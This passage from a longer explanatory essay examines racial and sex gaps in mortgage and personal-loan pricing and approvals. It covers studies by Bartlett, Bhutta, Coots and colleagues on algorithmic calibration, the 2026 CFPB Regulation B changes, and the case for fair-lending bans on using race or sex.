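*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) used this rule to look for racial gaps in mortgage prices. The fee depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, which together sort borrowers into a grid of 72 cells. The paper compared interest rates within cells, adjusting for the month of the loan, on about 3.6 million 30-year mortgages made between 2009 and 2015.

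Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest than other borrowers when they bought a home, and 3.6 more when they refinanced. On a $200,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $158 in the first year. Among borrowers with the same lender in the same county, the gaps were 5.2 and 2.0 basis points. The working paper estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at $765 million a year. In the published version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) estimated it at over $450 million and found particularly large gaps in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

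The two versions also differ on whether algorithms reduce the gaps. In the working paper, online lenders had gaps of 5.3 and 2.0 basis points, about 40% smaller than those of lenders overall. In the published version, online and other lenders had similar gaps on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and online lenders had smaller gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

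The gap at all lenders shrank between 2009 and 2015. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that online lenders may have increased competition or made it easier to shop around, but they say they can't prove the cause.

### When a price gap is a profit

These price gaps can arise even when lenders judge borrowers correctly. The lender knows what the loan costs it, and the extra interest is profit. In Becker's model, an employer loses money by acting on a prejudice, but here the lender earns more from the people it treats worse, so it has a reason to stop only if a rival takes its customers.

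Bartlett and colleagues think lenders may charge more in places with few competitors, or to people who are less likely to compare offers. The smaller gap in refinancing fits this explanation, because people who refinance have taken out a mortgage before and are usually in less of a hurry.

A model that the economist Hal Varian published in 1980 shows why shopping matters so much. Suppose lenders can charge up to 80 basis points above cost before a borrower gives up on the loan. A share s of borrowers compare every lender's offer and take the cheapest, while the rest accept the first offer they get. The average margin is then

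80 × (1 − s)

If 40% of one group compare offers and 30% of another do, and lenders can price the groups separately (for instance by branch), the first group pays 48 basis points above cost on average and the second pays 56. This gap of 8 basis points arises even if lenders make no errors about risk. The average doesn't depend on the number of lenders in this formula, so adding a third or a tenth lender doesn't lower it. A newcomer with a cheaper loan wins only the borrowers who see its offer. A website that gets more people to compare offers would help the second group more than a better credit model would.

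Some economists doubt that the gap is real. Borrowers can pay "discount points" up front in return for a lower rate, so a higher rate may only mean that someone paid less at the start. If $2,000 buys a rate 0.25 percentage points lower, a borrower who pays $632 less up front will have a rate 7.9 basis points higher. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, used data on rates, points and fees and found that differences in points offset the gaps in rates, and that total fees didn't differ by race.

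Bartlett and colleagues had no data on points, but they found a gap of 8.7 basis points among home buyers with other large debts and down payments of exactly 20%, who probably had little cash left for points. Zhang and Willen's *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* (2021) still found price differences by race in loans from 2018 and 2019, using a method that allows for borrowers preferring different mixes of points and interest.

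Black and Hispanic borrowers probably pay more for mortgages than white borrowers, but estimates of the gap vary. A Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation study found that they paid about six basis points more on conventional loans to buy a home, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance*. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) estimates gaps of one basis point for Black borrowers and two for Hispanic borrowers in 2018 and 2019. Two basis points on a $200,000 loan is $40 a year, so a rival would gain little by seeking out these customers.

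### What lenders add to a shared system

Bhutta and colleagues mainly studied whether applicants get a mortgage. The nearest thing to a shared model in this market is the three automated underwriting systems run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration. A lender enters the application and the system recommends whether to approve it, but the lender's underwriter makes the final decision. The systems can't use race or the applicant's neighbourhood.

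In nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, the systems recommended against 6% and lenders turned down 10%. Lenders disagreed with the systems on 9% of applications. These figures imply that lenders turned down about 6.5% of applications that the systems had passed and approved about 2.5% that the systems had rejected, or roughly two in five of the systems' rejections. An underwriter might, for example, overlook a blemish in a credit record because the applicant gave an explanation that the system didn't have. This is some of the best evidence that firms sharing a model can overrule its rejections, although the data don't show whether the borrowers approved this way repaid.

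More often, lenders were stricter than the system. They commonly add their own rules, called overlays, even when the government bears most of the credit risk, partly because they fear having to buy back a faulty loan. Lenders rejected 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The systems alone would have rejected 14% and 5%, a gap almost as wide, mainly because Black applicants had lower credit scores and more debt on average.

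After Bhutta and colleagues controlled for the system's recommendation, credit score, debts, deposit and other factors, Black applicants were still 2 percentage points more likely to be turned down than white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more likely. A study of Boston in the 1990s had found a gap of 8 points. Overlays, the extra rules that lenders add, seem to explain at least part of the remaining gaps. Among the 100 largest lenders, those that were strictest with white applicants also had the largest gaps, while the least strict had almost none. Stricter lenders also had fewer late payments on government-backed loans, so their overlays did screen out some risk.

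If prejudice caused the remaining gap, Becker's argument predicts a smaller gap where lenders compete harder. Bhutta and colleagues found that the gaps were, if anything, slightly smaller in counties where the four largest lenders had more of the market. They also found that the gap for Black applicants was about 2 points larger at online lenders than at other lenders. This contradicts Bartlett and colleagues' working paper, which found large gaps in rejections at lenders overall and none at online lenders. Bhutta and colleagues' results on rejections are more convincing because they had each applicant's own credit score, while Bartlett and colleagues had only neighbourhood figures.

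Lenders often blamed the extra refusals on incomplete applications or on information they couldn't verify. Black borrowers who got a mortgage were also far more likely to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. A rival lender could win some of these customers by helping them with the forms, even if it couldn't predict default any better.

### A profit test on personal loans

Personal loans are a better place to look for errors about risk, because no government grid sets the price. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a large US online platform that approves and prices loans without human involvement. The researchers had the platform's full set of risk variables and the repayment records of 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019.

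Their test, which comes from Becker, compares the lender's profit on different groups. Suppose a lender lends 100 for a year at 20% and recovers nothing from people who default. If 10% default, it gets back 108 and earns 8%. It earns 9.2% on a group where 9% default and 6.8% on a group where 11% do. A lender that judges risk correctly and faces strong competition should earn about the same on every group, so an unusually profitable group is probably paying too much for its risk.

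Comparing the default rates of two groups would be misleading. If a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 10%, and most people in one group have a risk of 2% while most in the other have 8%, the second group will default more often even though the lender treats both alike.

| Borrowers | Lender's annual return | Share who defaulted | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
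| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | 10.6% to 12.4% | 19.1% to 20.3% |

Women paid almost the same rate as men but defaulted less, so they were overcharged for their risk. Black borrowers paid slightly more than white borrowers, but not enough to cover their higher default rate, so their loans were underpriced for their risk.

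Coots and colleagues checked other explanations for the gaps. The platform set higher target returns on riskier loans, as a cautious lender might, but its targets were among the highest for men and Black borrowers, so caution would have produced the opposite pattern. The gaps could also arise if men and Black borrowers were better at turning down expensive offers. But similar gaps appeared when the researchers estimated returns on applications from 2021 to 2023 as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

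The most likely cause is poor calibration, meaning that a group's predicted risk doesn't match its actual default rate. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same variables, without race or sex. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's actual prices fit this pattern. Among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

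Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected the calibration for every group but barely improved overall accuracy. The measure that *Invisible Primes* used for Upstart's model rose from 66.5% to 66.7%, within the margin of error. A lender that compares models only by overall accuracy would never notice that one of them overcharges women.

A rival's possible gain is also small. The average loan to a woman was about $9,400, and its average balance over three years is a little over half of that. An extra return of 0.8 points on that balance is worth roughly $40 a year, or $125 over the life of the loan. That has to cover both the cost of finding the customer and the rate cut that would persuade her to switch.

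The platform's competitors may well make the same mistake. Coots and colleagues cite research finding that consumer credit scores also underestimate the risk of Black borrowers, and that scores overestimate women's risk in subprime lending. Their own data contain another hint. Women accepted 15.4% of the platform's offers in 2021 to 2023, and men 13.8%. If other lenders had been offering women fairer prices, women should have turned this platform down more often than men did. (Women may also have had fewer offers to choose from, or compared fewer.)

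These three studies are still indirect evidence about a shared error, because none of them follows one foundation model across several lenders. The audit covers one platform, and its race and sex labels were inferred mainly from names. The two mortgage studies cover many lenders in one market.

### What a rival may lawfully do

A rival lender that sees women are being overcharged could profit from the error most directly by using a model that includes sex and offering women lower rates, but US fair-lending law forbids this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibit "disparate treatment", which includes basing a lending decision on race or sex. As Bartlett and colleagues explain, a lender accused of disparate treatment can't defend itself by arguing that the practice was necessary for its business.

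A lender can look for lawful information that explains the difference. If women default less because of some financial factor, a model that measures that factor directly wouldn't need their sex as an input. Fannie Mae's system, for example, began to consider rent payments in 2021. But Coots and colleagues don't know which factors are missing or whether a lender could collect them. A new variable can also stand in for a forbidden one. In Bartlett and colleagues' example, the high school someone attended may indicate family wealth, which is relevant to default, but among equally wealthy people it may also indicate race.

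A lender can also audit its own loans using estimates of borrowers' race and sex, as regulators have done, and then choose among several models that use neither race nor sex. Since overall accuracy hardly changed in the Coots study, choosing a slightly less accurate model with fairer results might cost the lender very little. A court might ask whether choosing a model for its effect on women is a decision based on sex.

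A lender could also charge everyone by the same formula but advertise to attract more women. At the platform's returns, a lender whose borrowers are half women earns about 8.7%, and one whose borrowers are 90% women earns about 9.0%. The second could cut its rates by about 0.3 percentage points and still earn as much as the first, but women would still pay more than their risk justifies.

The rules changed in 2026. In April the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which took effect on July 21. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), it makes three main changes:

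- The Act no longer covers "disparate impact", where a neutral practice harms a protected group without a good reason.
- Lenders have more freedom to direct encouraging statements at particular groups, which should make the advertising route safer.
- For-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which the Act allows for disadvantaged groups or special social needs.

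Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives race, sex and religion as examples of the restricted characteristics, so a for-profit rival probably can't use such a program to reach overcharged women either. Nonprofit lenders may have some room to do so, because the restriction is on for-profit lenders.

The end of disparate-impact claims could affect shared errors in two ways. Before the rule, a lender whose model overcharged women risked a lawsuit, which gave it a reason to correct the model even if no competitor was exploiting the mistake. That reason is now weaker, and the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But the change lowers the legal risk for a rival that wants to use new kinds of data, as the CFPB's no-action letter did for Upstart.

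The rule's effect is still uncertain. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over it in October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second challenge. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has held covers disparate impact.

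### The case for the ban

When Congress passed these laws, loan officers decided who got credit and on what terms, and a ban on considering race or sex was an obvious way to limit their prejudice. Coots and colleagues argue that the ban can backfire when an algorithm makes the decision, because a model that ignores race and sex may misjudge whole groups. They present this as a conflict between the idea that fair lenders shouldn't look at race or sex and the idea that fairness means charging equally risky people the same price.

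Correcting the error would also hurt some of the people the law was meant to protect. Coots and colleagues estimate that a model that used race and sex would cut approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raise Black borrowers' average rate by 0.8 points. Approvals of women would rise by 1.5 points, and their average rate would hardly change. Without the ban, strong competition would push lenders towards the same result, since each would lose money by undercharging any group.

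There are good reasons not to want that. Every lender that used race accurately would charge more to a Black borrower who would certainly have repaid, because of how other people behaved. Higher payments could also cause some defaults, making the model's prediction partly self-fulfilling. The differences in risk may themselves come from earlier discrimination, for example by employers.

The ban is also much easier to enforce than a rule that allows lenders to use race only when it makes predictions more accurate. A regulator can check whether race is among a model's inputs, but checking whether a higher price for Black borrowers matches their true risk takes years of repayment data. Bhutta and colleagues found little remaining discrimination in mortgage approvals but warn that overt discrimination might not stay rare if enforcement weakened.

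The case is less clear for sex, because the ban seems to cost women money on this platform. A narrow exception that let lenders use sex only to lower a price would help the women who are overcharged. But lenders would have to recover the lost income, probably by charging more to men, who are already less profitable.
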